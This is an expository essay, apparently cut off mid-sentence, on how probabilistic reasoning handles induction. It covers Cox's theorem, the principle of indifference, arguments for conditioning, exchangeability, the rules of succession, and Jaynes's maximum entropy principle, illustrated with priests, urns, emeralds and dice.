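No entry is negative, and the entries sum to 1. A is true in the top two rows, which have a total probability of 0.1. X is true in 0.09 of that 0.1, so its probability given A is 0.9. Learning both A and B leaves only the top row, where the probability of X is 0.01. These numbers would be reasonable for two medicines that each cure most patients but are nearly always fatal in combination, so a theory of rational belief should allow them.

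The example works because A and B are so rarely true together that the top row hardly affects the figures for A alone or B alone. The same method works for six pieces of evidence. We make each larger combination much rarer than the smaller ones, then choose how much of each row goes to X, starting with the row where all six are true and working down.

Davis's claim holds only for values strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability of X given A is 1, then X is true in every possibility where A is true, including those where B is also true. The probability of X given both must then also be 1, provided that A and B can occur together. The reasoner also has less freedom after settling how probable the evidence is. In the example, the probability that A and B are both true could not exceed about 0.0101, because too little would then remain in the "only A" row to bring X up to 0.9.

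A set of k propositions has 2^k complete descriptions. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so the reasoner can choose 2^k − 1 of them freely. For X and its six pieces of evidence, that is 127 numbers. We can take these to be the 64 conditional probabilities of X and 63 probabilities for the combinations of evidence. For the priests, there are 2^400,000 − 1 numbers. Model A reduces these to one adjustable number, p, by assuming that only the fraction of males matters and giving that fraction a simple distribution. Model B leaves no adjustable numbers because it assumes that the individuals are independent.

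A usable model needs assumptions like these. Davis suggests that the number of parameters should be a small multiple of k, or at most of k², but notes that Cox's theorem gives no reason to expect such a model to exist. In one of Davis's examples, job applicants take a test of ten questions with a pass mark of five. The employer hires 90% of those who pass and rejects 90% of those who fail. Someone who knows the pass mark can predict 90% of the decisions correctly with a one-line rule. A general network that links the ten answers to the decision has 1,024 numbers to estimate, which Davis thinks would take about a million past applicants. A probabilistic model that includes the pass mark predicts no better than the one-line rule. Both rely on knowing how the employer uses the test, which the axioms don't specify.

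### A subject whose answers rise and fall

Davis also imagines a strange subject in the experiment with the priests. Before seeing any photographs, this subject gives "all priests are male" a probability of 0.1. The subject raises it to 0.9 after one photograph of a man, keeps it there after a second, and lowers it back to 0.1 after a third. If the subject believed that the photographs were a random sample, the probability could never fall, because a photograph of a man counts only against possibilities in which some priests are women.

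Still, a probabilistic model can produce these answers. Suppose the subject thinks that the experimenter will show only men whether or not all priests are male, so the sexes in the photographs are no evidence at all. But the subject also thinks that the number of photographs depends on the truth of Φ:

| Photographs the experimenter plans to show | If Φ is true | If Φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9877 |
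| Exactly one | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0.9877 | 0 |
| More than two | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |

The corresponding table in Davis's paper contains slips, but these values give the right answers. The first photograph shows that the plan was not "none". The remaining probability is 0.1 for Φ and 0.9 × 0.0123, or about 0.011, for its negation, so the probability of Φ rises to 0.9. The second photograph rules out a plan of exactly one, which the subject already thought impossible, so the probability doesn't change. After the third, only "more than two" remains. That plan was equally probable whether or not Φ was true, so the probability of Φ returns to 0.1.

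This subject is odd because of what they believe about this experimenter, not because they take the experimenter's intentions into account. Cox's requirements do not address those beliefs. Davis notes that Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schultz also took the experimenter's intentions into account in a 2010 paper on how infants generalize from samples. Davis adds that the model does not explain the answers, since its numbers could be set to whatever values reproduced them.

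### Equal knowledge, equal plausibility

Jaynes worked out starting probabilities, rather than leaving them to taste, from the requirement that equal states of knowledge receive equal plausibilities. This is the only one of his requirements that he did not need to derive the rules for "and" and "not".

Suppose a robot knows only that a coin is under one of three cups. Let A₁ stand for "the coin is under the left cup" and A₂ for "the coin is under the middle cup". Now swap the two labels, so that A₁ refers to the middle cup. Relabelling doesn't change how plausible the robot finds either cup. But the robot knows nothing that distinguishes the cups, so it knows the same about A₁ after the swap as before and must give A₁ the same plausibility. The left and middle cups are therefore equally plausible. The same argument applies to any other pair, so each cup gets a probability of 1/3.

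In general, if exactly one of n statements is true and the information does not distinguish between them, each gets a probability of 1/n. Jaynes follows John Maynard Keynes in calling this the *principle of indifference*. It goes beyond Cox's theorem by turning a description of what someone knows into numbers. If a reasoner knew nothing that distinguished the four people, the principle would rule out many of the sixteen random numbers from earlier.

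It does not choose between the two reasoners with the population of four, though. A person who knows nothing about priests might reasonably grant that no individual priest is special and that the sexes are on a par. Renaming the priests turns one arrangement with three men into another. Exchanging "male" and "female" throughout turns it into an arrangement with three women. But neither change ever turns it into four men. Jaynes's requirement therefore sorts the sixteen arrangements into groups whose members are equally probable, and leaves open how to divide the probability among the groups:

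| Group | Arrangements | If all arrangements are equal | If all counts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same sex | 2 | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| Three of one sex, one of the other | 8 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Two of each | 6 | 3/8 | 1/5 |

Both columns satisfy the two symmetries, and so do Models A and B for the larger population. To narrow the choice, the reasoner would also have to judge either that "all four are men" and "the first three are men and the last is a woman" are interchangeable, or that the five counts are. Neither judgment follows from treating the people alike and the sexes alike.

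A reasoner who applies indifference directly to a list of cases has the same problem, because the answer depends on the list. For "all four are male", the sixteen arrangements again give 1/16 and the five counts give 1/5, while a list containing only "all male" and "not all male" gives 1/2. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* defends equal probabilities as the basis of all probability and accepts even the answer of 1/2. On its account, someone who distinguishes only between A and "not A" should give A a probability of 1/2, even if A is "the sun will rise tomorrow". If that seems wrong, the paper locates the fault in how the person defined the possibilities. It holds that the possibilities should be indivisible and follow from a model of what exists, and that anyone who thinks one of them can be divided further prefers a different model. This makes the calculation objective, but only after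 a model has been chosen.

Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, observes that the principle of indifference is only a heuristic in ordinary probability theory and has no rigorous formulation there. A probability function can give two possibilities the same number, but it cannot express that someone is equally ignorant about them. Swanson constructs a larger system of logic to state the principle precisely.

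### A theorem that does produce numbers

The best candidate for a theorem that goes further than Cox's comes from Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*. In ordinary logic, whether a conclusion follows from a premise depends on those two things alone. Van Horn asks the same of plausibility. There is to be one plausibility function for every subject, and its value may depend only on a statement A and a premise X, both built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". Whatever else the reasoner knows has to go into X. The function must meet four requirements:

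- Replacing X by a logically equivalent premise, or A by a statement that is equivalent given X, makes no difference.
- Defining a new symbol as an abbreviation makes no difference to statements that don't use it.
- Adding a consistent premise that shares no basic statements with A or X makes no difference.
- If X guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not that A is true whenever B is, then A is less plausible than B.

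These requirements don't involve F or S, or even assume that plausibilities are numbers. Yet they determine every plausibility, apart from the choice of scale. A *truth assignment* labels each basic statement true or false. The probability of A given X must be the fraction of the truth assignments satisfying X in which A is also true. If X is the statement that a die shows exactly one of its six faces and that the face is odd, three truth assignments satisfy it. "The die shows 1 or 2" is true in one of them, so its probability given X is 1/3.

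To prove this, suppose that n truth assignments satisfy X, and that A is true in m of them. We can define a new symbol for each of the n assignments, meaning "this is the one that holds". These definitions don't change the plausibility of A, and A is now equivalent to "one of these m new symbols is true". We can also define the old symbols in terms of the new ones and then drop the old ones. That leaves n alternatives, with A true in m of them, so the plausibility can depend only on m and n. Adding an irrelevant premise with k alternatives of its own multiplies both numbers by k and must not change the plausibility, so only the ratio m/n matters. The last requirement ensures that a larger ratio means a higher plausibility.

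A commenter on Van Horn's online summary, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, objected that the last requirement makes a strong assumption by giving every logically possible world a probability above zero. The reply was that a reasoner whose premise does not rule out a world has no basis for calling it impossible. That seems fair, but it doesn't help much with general laws, because a probability can be above zero and still far too small to matter.

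If each priest has one basic statement, "this priest is male", and there are no further premises, then n priests have 2^n possible truth assignments. Photographs showing that k of the priests are men leave 2^(n−k) of these. All the priests are male in only one of them, so the probability of Φ is 2^−(n−k), as in Model B.

The first two requirements already lead to this result for the next photograph. Van Horn shows that they allow us to replace any one basic statement with its negation, in both the premise and the conclusion, without changing the plausibility. The premise that the first 399,999 priests are men doesn't mention the last priest, so it stays the same when we replace "the last priest is male" with its negation. Given that premise, "the last priest is male" and "the last priest is not male" must therefore be equally plausible.

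This symmetry is much stronger than one that exchanges "male" and "female" for everyone at once. It holds because the basic statements are symbols with no internal structure. Nothing in them shows that being male is the same property in one priest as in another, and without that we can't generalize from some priests to others. The requirements also let us rename the symbols, so "priest 1 is male" can become "baby 1 is male" without changing any plausibility. With only the photographs in the premise, the theorem yields Model B for both the babies and the priests. It could yield different models for the two experiments only if the premises differed.

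### Putting background knowledge into the premise

Van Horn knows that this is the prior Carnap rejected, and replies with a passage from Jaynes. Jaynes thought that Carnap was looking for a general rule of induction that does not exist, because different prior information calls for different rules. Carnap's preferred function for a single property amounts to the flat prior over the fraction of males. This function breaks the third requirement because it lets the sexes of some people count as evidence about the sex of another when no premise connects them. Van Horn fixes this by putting the connection into the premise.

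Extra premises can make probabilities unequal even though every truth assignment counts the same. Van Horn illustrates this with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes stand in a row, each with two drawers. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the middle box and find gold. There are then six possible arrangements of the coins across all three boxes. The middle box holds two gold coins in four of them, so the probability that its other drawer holds gold is 2/3. Considering the middle box alone would leave only two cases, gold or silver in the other drawer, and wrongly suggest a probability of 1/2.

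Van Horn reproduces the flat prior by adding two kinds of hidden detail to the premise. The first is that the chance of an individual being male is exactly one of the values 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, where K is a large whole number. The second is that every individual is in exactly one of K numbered states. If the chance is k/K, the individuals in states 1 to k are male and the others are not. Counting truth assignments then makes all K + 1 chances equally probable. (The paper misprints this probability as 1/(k + 1), with a lowercase k.) Given any one of these chances, each individual is male with that probability, independently of the others. The result approaches the flat prior as K grows.

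Van Horn wants K to be large in order to get a close approximation, but the theorem accepts any K, and the choice matters a great deal. One of the K + 1 chances is exactly 1, so "all priests are male" starts with a probability of about 1/(K + 1). For 400,000 priests, the probability that all are male develops as follows:

| Male photographs seen | K = 9 | K = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
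| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

With K = 9 the reasoner has a coarse version of Model A with p = 0.1, and learns slightly faster than a reasoner using Model A. With K = 99 the same reasoner still thinks after eleven photographs that there are probably some women priests. K sets how finely a scale is divided, but it plays the same role as p in Model A. Van Horn also sketches how to encode any continuous prior over the fraction of males, using further hidden quantities and a limiting process. The theorem can therefore accommodate many priors, each with its own premise.

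These premises don't describe anything the person looking at the photographs knows, which is a problem even though, as a defender could point out, deductive logic doesn't supply its own premises either. Someone who has never heard who can become a priest does not know that there are exactly ten possible chances of a priest being male, or that every priest is in one of nine numbered states. Those statements are included to make the count give a particular result, so whoever writes them must already have chosen that result.

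Van Horn leaves open whether premises of this form can express all relevant background knowledge, or whether some of it consists of "soft" relationships, which are tendencies for things to go together. Most people's knowledge about priests seems soft in this sense. Some religious offices admit only one sex, which makes an all-male priesthood a serious possibility, but this knowledge does not supply a numerical probability for it.

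## How conditioning on evidence depends on the prior

A prior model fixes the probability of every hypothesis given any evidence that has nonzero probability under the prior. Under Cox's theorem, a reasoner may start with any probabilities, but those probabilities then determine how the reasoner must respond to evidence.

For example, the reasoner who spread probability evenly over the possible numbers of males in a population of four gave a probability of 4/5 to "all four are male" after seeing three male photographs. Someone who would prefer 1/2 has to change the prior.

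### Whether a reasoner has to condition

The product rule relates probabilities that a reasoner holds at the same time. As the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967, it therefore does not determine what to believe once the evidence arrives. Someone using Model A with p = 0.1 holds in advance that Φ has a probability of 0.33 given three male photographs. If this person then sees the photographs and gives Φ a probability of 0.9, the old and new sets of probabilities are each internally consistent. Setting the new P(H) equal to the old P(H | E) requires an additional assumption. *Probability*, a textbook chapter on Princeton University's website, introduces conditioning as "the simplest answer" to the question of how new probabilities should relate to old ones.

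Jaynes's notation avoids the problem by making every plausibility relative to stated information, so there is no bare P(H) that could change. Before the photographs, the robot has information K and uses p(Φ | K). Afterwards it has E and K and uses p(Φ | E and K). Both are values of the same function, and the product rule connects them. But this assumes that the robot keeps using the same function, which Hacking said needed an argument. Jaynes could appeal to his requirement that equal states of knowledge receive equal plausibilities. The robot could have worked out in advance what a robot that knew E should believe, and once it learns E, it is in the same state of knowledge and should believe the same things.

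Other defences try to show what goes wrong for people who don't condition. The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument in the 1970s. Suppose the reasoner with the population of four, who gives a probability of 1/4 to the first three people being male, plans to adopt 1/2 instead of 4/5 for "all four are male" after seeing three males. Suppose also that this reasoner will buy or sell any bet at its expected value. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the reasoner two tickets:

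- The first costs $80 and pays $100 if all four people are male. The bookmaker refunds the price if the first three are not all male.
- The second costs $7.50 and pays $30 if the first three are all male.

Both prices are fair by the reasoner's current probabilities. If the photographs include a female, the reasoner gets the $80 back but loses the $7.50. If they show three males, the second ticket pays $30, and the bookmaker buys back the first for $50, which the reasoner now considers a fair price. The reasoner has then paid $87.50 and received $80, again losing $7.50. If the reasoner instead planned to adopt a probability above 4/5, the bookmaker would win by reversing each purchase and sale.

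The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker can use the same strategy against a married couple. If the two disagree about a probability, the bookmaker can buy a bet from one and sell it to the other at a sure profit, but nobody concludes that either of them is irrational. The couple's guaranteed combined loss shows only that their beliefs differ. We would need a further reason to think that one person's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday must fit together more closely than the beliefs of a husband and wife.

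Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published a defence in 2006 that does not involve bets. They asked which plan for responding to evidence a reasoner should expect to lead to the most accurate beliefs. We can measure inaccuracy by a penalty of (1 − q)² for giving a probability of q to a true statement and q² for giving it to a false one. If the reasoner's probability for H given E is c, the expected penalty for adopting q after learning E is

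c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The expected penalty is smallest when q = c, the value that conditioning gives. For the reasoner above, c is 4/5, so conditioning has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for switching to 1/2.

But these expectations come from the reasoner's own prior. Someone whose prior for the Brazilian babies is Model A will expect conditioning on Model A to give the most accurate results. The prices in the betting argument also depend on the prior. So even if these arguments succeed, they only give people a reason to stick to whatever prior they have.

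### Three ways to fill an urn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Inductive Bias* (2007) of how much a prior settles in advance. An urn contains ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and the first three are red. The probability that the fourth is also red depends on what the reasoner knows about how the urn was filled:

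- If it held five red and five white balls, two of the remaining seven are red, so the probability is 2/7.
- If someone picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and then made each ball red with that chance, the three red balls suggest that the chance was high. The probability is now 4/5.
- If a monkey tossed in the balls, each with an independent 1/4 chance of being red, the probability is still 1/4. Jaynes called this the "binomial monkey prior".

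All of these answers follow from the probabilities that the reasoner gave to runs of red balls before the first draw:

| How the urn was filled | First ball red | First three red | First four red | Fourth red, given three red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five red, five white | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |
| Unknown chance, all values equally probable | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Monkey with a 1/4 chance of red | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |

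The last column is the "first four red" column divided by the "first three red" column. In the first two cases, each ball considered separately has a probability of 1/2 of being red, so single-ball probabilities don't distinguish the priors. But drawing three red balls lowers the probability that the next is red in one case and raises it in the other. With a monkey that used a fair coin, the probability would also start at 1/2 and would stay there.

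The reasoner with the monkey does learn something about the urn as a whole. Before the first draw, the expected number of red balls among the original ten is 2.5. After three red draws it is 4.75, the three red balls plus a quarter of the remaining seven, so the whole increase comes from balls already drawn.

In machine learning, *inductive bias* means the assumptions that a learning program must add to its data before its predictions follow logically. Yudkowsky proposes a more general definition, in which a Bayesian's inductive bias is the prior over sequences of observations. Learning is faster when the prior concentrates probability on the kinds of sequences that actually occur. Because probabilities must sum to 1, putting more probability on other sequences leaves less for these, which slows learning or even sends it in the wrong direction. In reply to a comment, Yudkowsky compares the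 prior to a camera and sense data to light. Nearly all the detail in a photograph comes from the light, but a rock left in the same light would not record a picture.

Jaynes's "poorly informed robot" is about as useful as the rock. It knows only which sequences of results are possible and assigns them equal probability, as in Model B, so its probability for red is always 1/2. Jaynes does not think the robot reasons badly. It has no information connecting the draws, so it has no grounds for using one to predict the next.

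According to *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026), the logician George Boole noticed in 1854 that assigning equal probabilities to all sequences prevents learning. The same fact underlies the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under such a prior. For example, an algorithm that predicts more of the same and one that predicts a change are each expected to be right half the time.

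### Green, blue and grue

Neth reduces the problem to two emeralds, each either green or blue. The four possible sequences are GG, GB, BG and BB, where GB means the first is green and the second blue. Someone who gives each sequence a probability of 1/4 cannot learn anything about the second emerald from the first. Someone who instead gives equal probabilities to "two green", "one of each" and "two blue" will expect the second emerald to match the first.

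The third option uses an invented color from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Neth's version, an emerald is *grue* if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. It is *bleen* if it comes first and is blue, or comes second and is green. The sequence GB therefore consists of two grue emeralds and BG of two bleen ones, while GG and BB each contain one of both kinds. A reasoner could give equal probabilities to "two grue", "one of each" and "two bleen":

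| What is equally probable | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give each emerald an even chance of being green, and each comes from spreading probability evenly over a list. But under the third, seeing a green emerald makes the next one more likely to be blue. A reasoner with this prior still generalizes, though in terms of grue. If the first emerald is grue, the probability that the second is grue rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

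The rules of probability do not favor the words "green" and "blue" over "grue" and "bleen". We might call grue artificial because its definition depends on when an emerald turns up, and people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could say the same about green. They could define a green emerald as one that is grue and comes first, or is bleen and comes second.

We can define the same kind of property for the priests: one of the first thousand photographed has it if he is a man, and any later priest has it if she is a woman. If the first thousand photographs all show men, then all thousand priests have the property. A reasoner who had given every possible count of priests with the property the same probability would now be 1001/1002 sure that the next priest has it, and is therefore a woman.

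### When order makes no difference

One way to exclude priors like this is to require *exchangeability*, which means that rearranging the results never changes their joint probability. For example, "male, male, female" must be as probable as "female, male, male". The philosopher W. E. Johnson introduced the idea in 1924, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently.

The grue prior for two emeralds passes this test, because GB and BG are equally probable. It would suit someone who draws both emeralds from an urn and is two-thirds confident that the urn holds one of each color. The prior fails with three emeralds if the second and third count as grue when they are blue. GBB is then all grue and has a probability of 1/4, while the rearranged sequence BBG has a probability of 1/12.

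Neth points out, however, that we could just as well require exchangeability for grue and bleen. A prior that is certain of GB meets that requirement, since both emeralds are then grue. That prior is strange for random sampling, because an urn with one green and one blue emerald could produce them in either order. This reason to prefer ordinary exchangeability rests on beliefs about the sampling rather than on anyone's vocabulary. Neth adds that for a subjectivist, who regards probabilities as personal opinions, no objective reason favors one kind of exchangeability over the other.

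Davis's experiments fit ordinary exchangeability well. If the photographs are a random sample shown in random order, every order of the same photographs is equally probable, whatever the mix of sexes among the priests or babies.

Exchangeability also makes a prior much simpler. All arrangements with the same number of males are equally probable, so the reasoner only has to assign a probability to each possible number of males. For 400,000 priests, this reduces the number of probabilities the reasoner can choose freely from 2^400,000 − 1 to 400,000. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) describes an exchangeable prior as a row of urns, one for each possible number of males. The reasoner picks an urn at random, using the prior's probabilities for those numbers, and then draws out all the balls. This is the finite form of *de Finetti's representation theorem*.

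The better-known form, which de Finetti proved in 1931, applies to observations that could continue forever. If every finite stretch of them is exchangeable, then with probability 1 the fraction of males settles down to some limit θ. The probability of any particular sequence of n observations with k males is

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ)

Here μ is the *mixing distribution*, which gives the reasoner's probabilities for the values of θ. The reasoner therefore makes the same predictions as someone who thinks the results come from tossing a coin with an unknown bias θ. There need not be any coin, or any real chance for θ to describe. De Finetti derived the unknown bias from the judgment that the order of the results makes no difference.

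Real populations are finite, but this seldom matters. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, which implies that the probabilities for the first k of n exchangeable observations are within 4k/n of those from some mixture of this kind. For a hundred photographs from a population of 400,000 priests, the difference is at most 0.001. The finite size does matter for the urn with five red and five white balls, where drawing a red ball without replacement makes the next one less likely to be red. That could never happen in an infinite exchangeable sequence, because a red ball can only shift probability toward higher values of θ.

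Models A and B are both exchangeable and differ only in the mixing distribution. Model B puts all of its probability on θ = 1/2. Model A puts probability p on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1, and spreads the rest evenly between them.

De Finetti saw his theorem as an answer to David Hume's question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. After many observations, the reasoner's probabilities for θ concentrate around the observed frequency, almost regardless of the mixing distribution. Zabell calls this a "coherence explanation of induction". To be consistent, anyone who judges past and future cases to be exchangeable must expect similar frequencies in both.

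Model B is an exception because it puts all of its probability on a single value, so no data can change that distribution. Neth notes that also requiring every sequence to have a positive probability would not exclude Model B. So a person who accepts exchangeability has a reason to learn from experience only if the mixing distribution gives probability to more than one value.

Because of this exception, someone who uses Model B for the priests will never recover from the mistake, while someone who uses Model A for the babies will go badly wrong only as long as all the photographs show the same sex. Once the photographs include both sexes, conditioning removes both of Model A's lumps, and the even spread that remains follows the data. After six boys and five girls, for example, Model A gives the next baby a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54, of being a boy.

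Exchangeable priors also have a limitation, which Neth illustrates with the pattern GBGBGBGBGB of green and blue emeralds. At some point it seems reasonable to expect the alternation to continue. But predictions from an exchangeable prior depend only on the number of emeralds of each color, not on their order. If the prior gives equal probability to all frequencies of green, the probability that the next emerald is green is 1/2. If it is green, the probability that the following one is also green rises to 7/13, although the next color in the pattern is blue.

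A reasoner who wants to learn such patterns must treat order as informative. For instance, the reasoner could keep separate counts of what follows a green emerald and what follows a blue one. In the ten emeralds above, an emerald followed a blue one four times, and it was green each time. Applying an even spread to those four cases alone gives the next emerald a 5/6 probability of being green. The person looking at the photographs might reason similarly. If men and women alternated perfectly for long enough, most people would stop believing that the sample was random.

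### Giving a general law its own probability

An even spread over θ leads to *Laplace's rule of succession*. After k cases that all agree, the next one will also agree with probability (k+1)/(k+2). With k = 3, this gives the 4/5 for the urn. Laplace notoriously applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1.

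The same prior assigns a much lower probability to long runs. The probability that the next z cases will all agree is (k+1)/(k+z+1), which is 1/2 when z is k + 1 and approaches zero as z grows. From Laplace's figures, Zabell calculates a probability of 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

A uniform prior over a continuous range assigns probability zero to every single value, including θ = 1, and conditioning on any amount of evidence leaves a probability of zero unchanged. In a finite population, the universal generalization Φ starts with a probability slightly above zero, but for the 400,000 priests it was still far too low for the evidence to make Φ probable.

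Some people accepted the result, including De Morgan, who wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future will always match the past. Zabell calls this response "stonewalling". Wrinch and Jeffreys instead proposed changing the prior by adding lumps of probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues credit Haldane with the first specific rule of this kind, in 1932.

Haldane's rule, in its simplest form, gives the general law a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over θ. A run of k agreeing cases is certain if the law is true and has a probability of 1/(k+1) otherwise, so after such a run the odds on the law are k + 1 to 1, a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). Laplace's rule gives that same probability only to the next case agreeing. Under Haldane's rule, the next case can disagree only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/(k+2). If the law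 is false, Laplace's rule applies, and the next case disagrees with probability 1/(k+2). The next case therefore agrees with probability 1 − 1/(k+2)² under Haldane's rule.

| Agreeing cases so far | Laplace: next one agrees | Haldane: next one agrees | Laplace: as many again plus one all agree | Haldane: as many again plus one all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
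| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

Applied to the sun, Haldane's rule puts the chance of any missed sunrise in the next 4,000 years at about one in four million.

Haldane's lump is at one end of the scale, which suits someone who already has a particular law in mind. The person looking at the priests does not know which sex the law might favor, so Model A has a lump at each end. The first photograph rules out one of the two laws but leaves the probability that all priests are of the same sex at 2p. Only later photographs can raise it. Wagenmakers and colleagues find a similar idea in the Greek physician Galen, who wrote in the second century that a single observation cannot show whether something happens always, usually, half the time or rarely.

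One might hope to derive the mixing distribution from general conditions on prediction, so that nobody has to choose the lumps. Johnson proposed such a condition, the *sufficientness postulate*. It requires the probability that the next case is of a certain type to depend only on the number of cases so far and how many of them were of that type. Suppose that there are t types, all treated alike, and that k of the n cases so far were of the type in question. If t is at least three and the cases are exchangeable but not independent, the probability must be

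(k + c)/(n + tc)

for some positive number c. Carnap later arrived at the same family of rules independently.

The postulate does not determine c. With only two types, it does not restrict the predictions, so the formula has to be assumed. If we assume it for the priests, three male photographs give the next priest a probability of 0.80 of being male when c is 1, but only 0.51 when c is 100. As c grows, the predictions approach those of Model B. No value of c gives a general law about an endless sequence a probability above zero. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers relaxed the postulate so that predictions could also depend on how many types had appeared so far. The relaxed postulate allows the lumps again but does not determine their sizes.

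Zabell argues that leaving out the lumps is not neutral, because someone who gives a general law a probability of zero is certain that it is false. This is a good argument against Laplace's prior in an endless sequence, but it only supports giving the law some probability above zero, and in a finite population even Model B does that. To generalize from a handful of photographs, a person needs a much larger lump. The economist Francis Edgeworth, whom Zabell quotes, wrote in 1922 that this initial probability must come "from some other source than the instances examined".

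## What the maximum entropy principle takes in and gives out

In 1957, Jaynes proposed the *maximum entropy principle* as a general source for such starting probabilities. It turns partial information about a situation into a single probability distribution. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes again required that equal states of knowledge receive equal plausibilities. The statistician Leonard Savage and his followers allowed people with the same information to assign different probabilities. Jaynes replied that personal opinions of this kind belong to psychology and have "no place in applied statistics".

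To use the principle, a reasoner supplies a list of possibilities and one or more *constraints*, conditions that the probabilities must satisfy. A constraint usually fixes an average. For continuous quantities, the reasoner also supplies a background measure, which specifies what counts as an even spread. The reasoner then adopts the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the constraints.

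The constraints have to come from what Jaynes calls *testable* information, meaning that we can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100" is not, even if we respect Jones's judgment. Jaynes left it to others to find a use for untestable information. Most people's knowledge about priests, as it stands, is closer to this kind.

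### From an average to a distribution

The principle measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability by its *entropy*, a formula from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, a distribution that puts all the probability on one face of a die has an entropy of 0. Splitting the probability equally between two faces gives 0.69, and splitting it equally among all six gives 1.79, the highest value for six faces. So with no constraints, the maximum entropy principle gives every possibility on the list the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

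Jaynes's best-known example comes from lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, which *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes. Someone has tossed a die very many times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, not the 3.5 we would expect from a fair die. What probability should we give each face on the next toss?

Many distributions over the faces of a die have an average of 4.5. One gives 6 a probability of 0.5 and every other face 0.1. Another splits the probability equally between 3 and 6. Jaynes treated the observed average as a constraint on the probabilities, a step some critics reject. Of the distributions with that average, he looked for the one with the largest entropy.

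The method of *Lagrange multipliers* finds it. We add each condition to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number:

−Σ pₙ log pₙ + α(Σ pₙ − 1) + λ(Σ n pₙ − 4.5)

At the maximum, a small change in any one pₙ leaves this total unchanged. Differentiating with respect to pₙ therefore gives

−log pₙ − 1 + α + λn = 0

The logarithm of pₙ rises or falls in a straight line as n increases, so pₙ itself is exponential:

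pₙ = e^(λn) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An average of 4.5 requires λ to be about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Moving a little probability between faces also shows why the ratio is constant. If we take some from face 2 and give half of it to face 1 and half to face 3, the average stays the same. This raises the entropy if p₂² is larger than p₁ × p₃, and the opposite move raises it if p₂² is smaller. At the maximum, p₂² must therefore equal p₁ × p₃, so p₂/p₁ equals p₃/p₂. The same is true for every other run of three faces.

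If several averages are given, the exponent has one term for each. Jaynes points out that the reasoner need not check whether the pieces of information overlap, because the multiplier of a redundant constraint comes out as zero. If the constraints contradict one another, the equations have no solution.

### What goes on the list

The answer also depends on how the reasoner lists the possibilities. On an ordinary die, the 1, 4 and 5 look the same after a quarter turn, but the 2, 3 and 6 do not. Someone who listed every pattern that can appear on top would therefore have nine possibilities instead of six. Maximizing entropy over these nine, with the average still at 4.5, gives 6 a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.35.

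Nobody would recommend this list, since we know that a quarter turn has nothing to do with which face lands on top. But that knowledge is about dice and is not part of the entropy formula, which works equally well with either list. Van Enk reports that Teddy Seidenfeld raised a similar difficulty in 1986, using the side faces that are visible after a toss.

Van Enk also applies the principle at another level, to the die's unknown chances of landing on each face. We maximize the entropy of a distribution over the possible sets of six chances, taking an even spread over them as the background measure. With the same average of 4.5, the probability of a 6 is now 0.380. This approach also gives error bars. The standard deviation for the chance of a 6 is 0.214, which is large enough that van Enk thinks it rather futile to argue over whether 0.347 or 0.380 is the better answer.

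The two solutions differ more in what they imply about repeated tosses. In 1978 Jaynes acknowledged that the original solution covers only a single toss and doesn't determine the probability of two particular results in a row. A distribution over chances does determine it, and gives two 6s in a row a probability of 0.380² + 0.214², or about 0.19, whereas independent tosses would give 0.14. The probability is higher because the first 6 is evidence that the die favors 6. As with the urns, the probabilities for a single case don't determine how one observation affects the probability of the next.

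### The counting argument

Jaynes's main justification for the principle is that high-entropy frequencies can come about in more ways. If N tosses produce m₁ ones, m₂ twos and so on, the number of sequences with exactly those counts is

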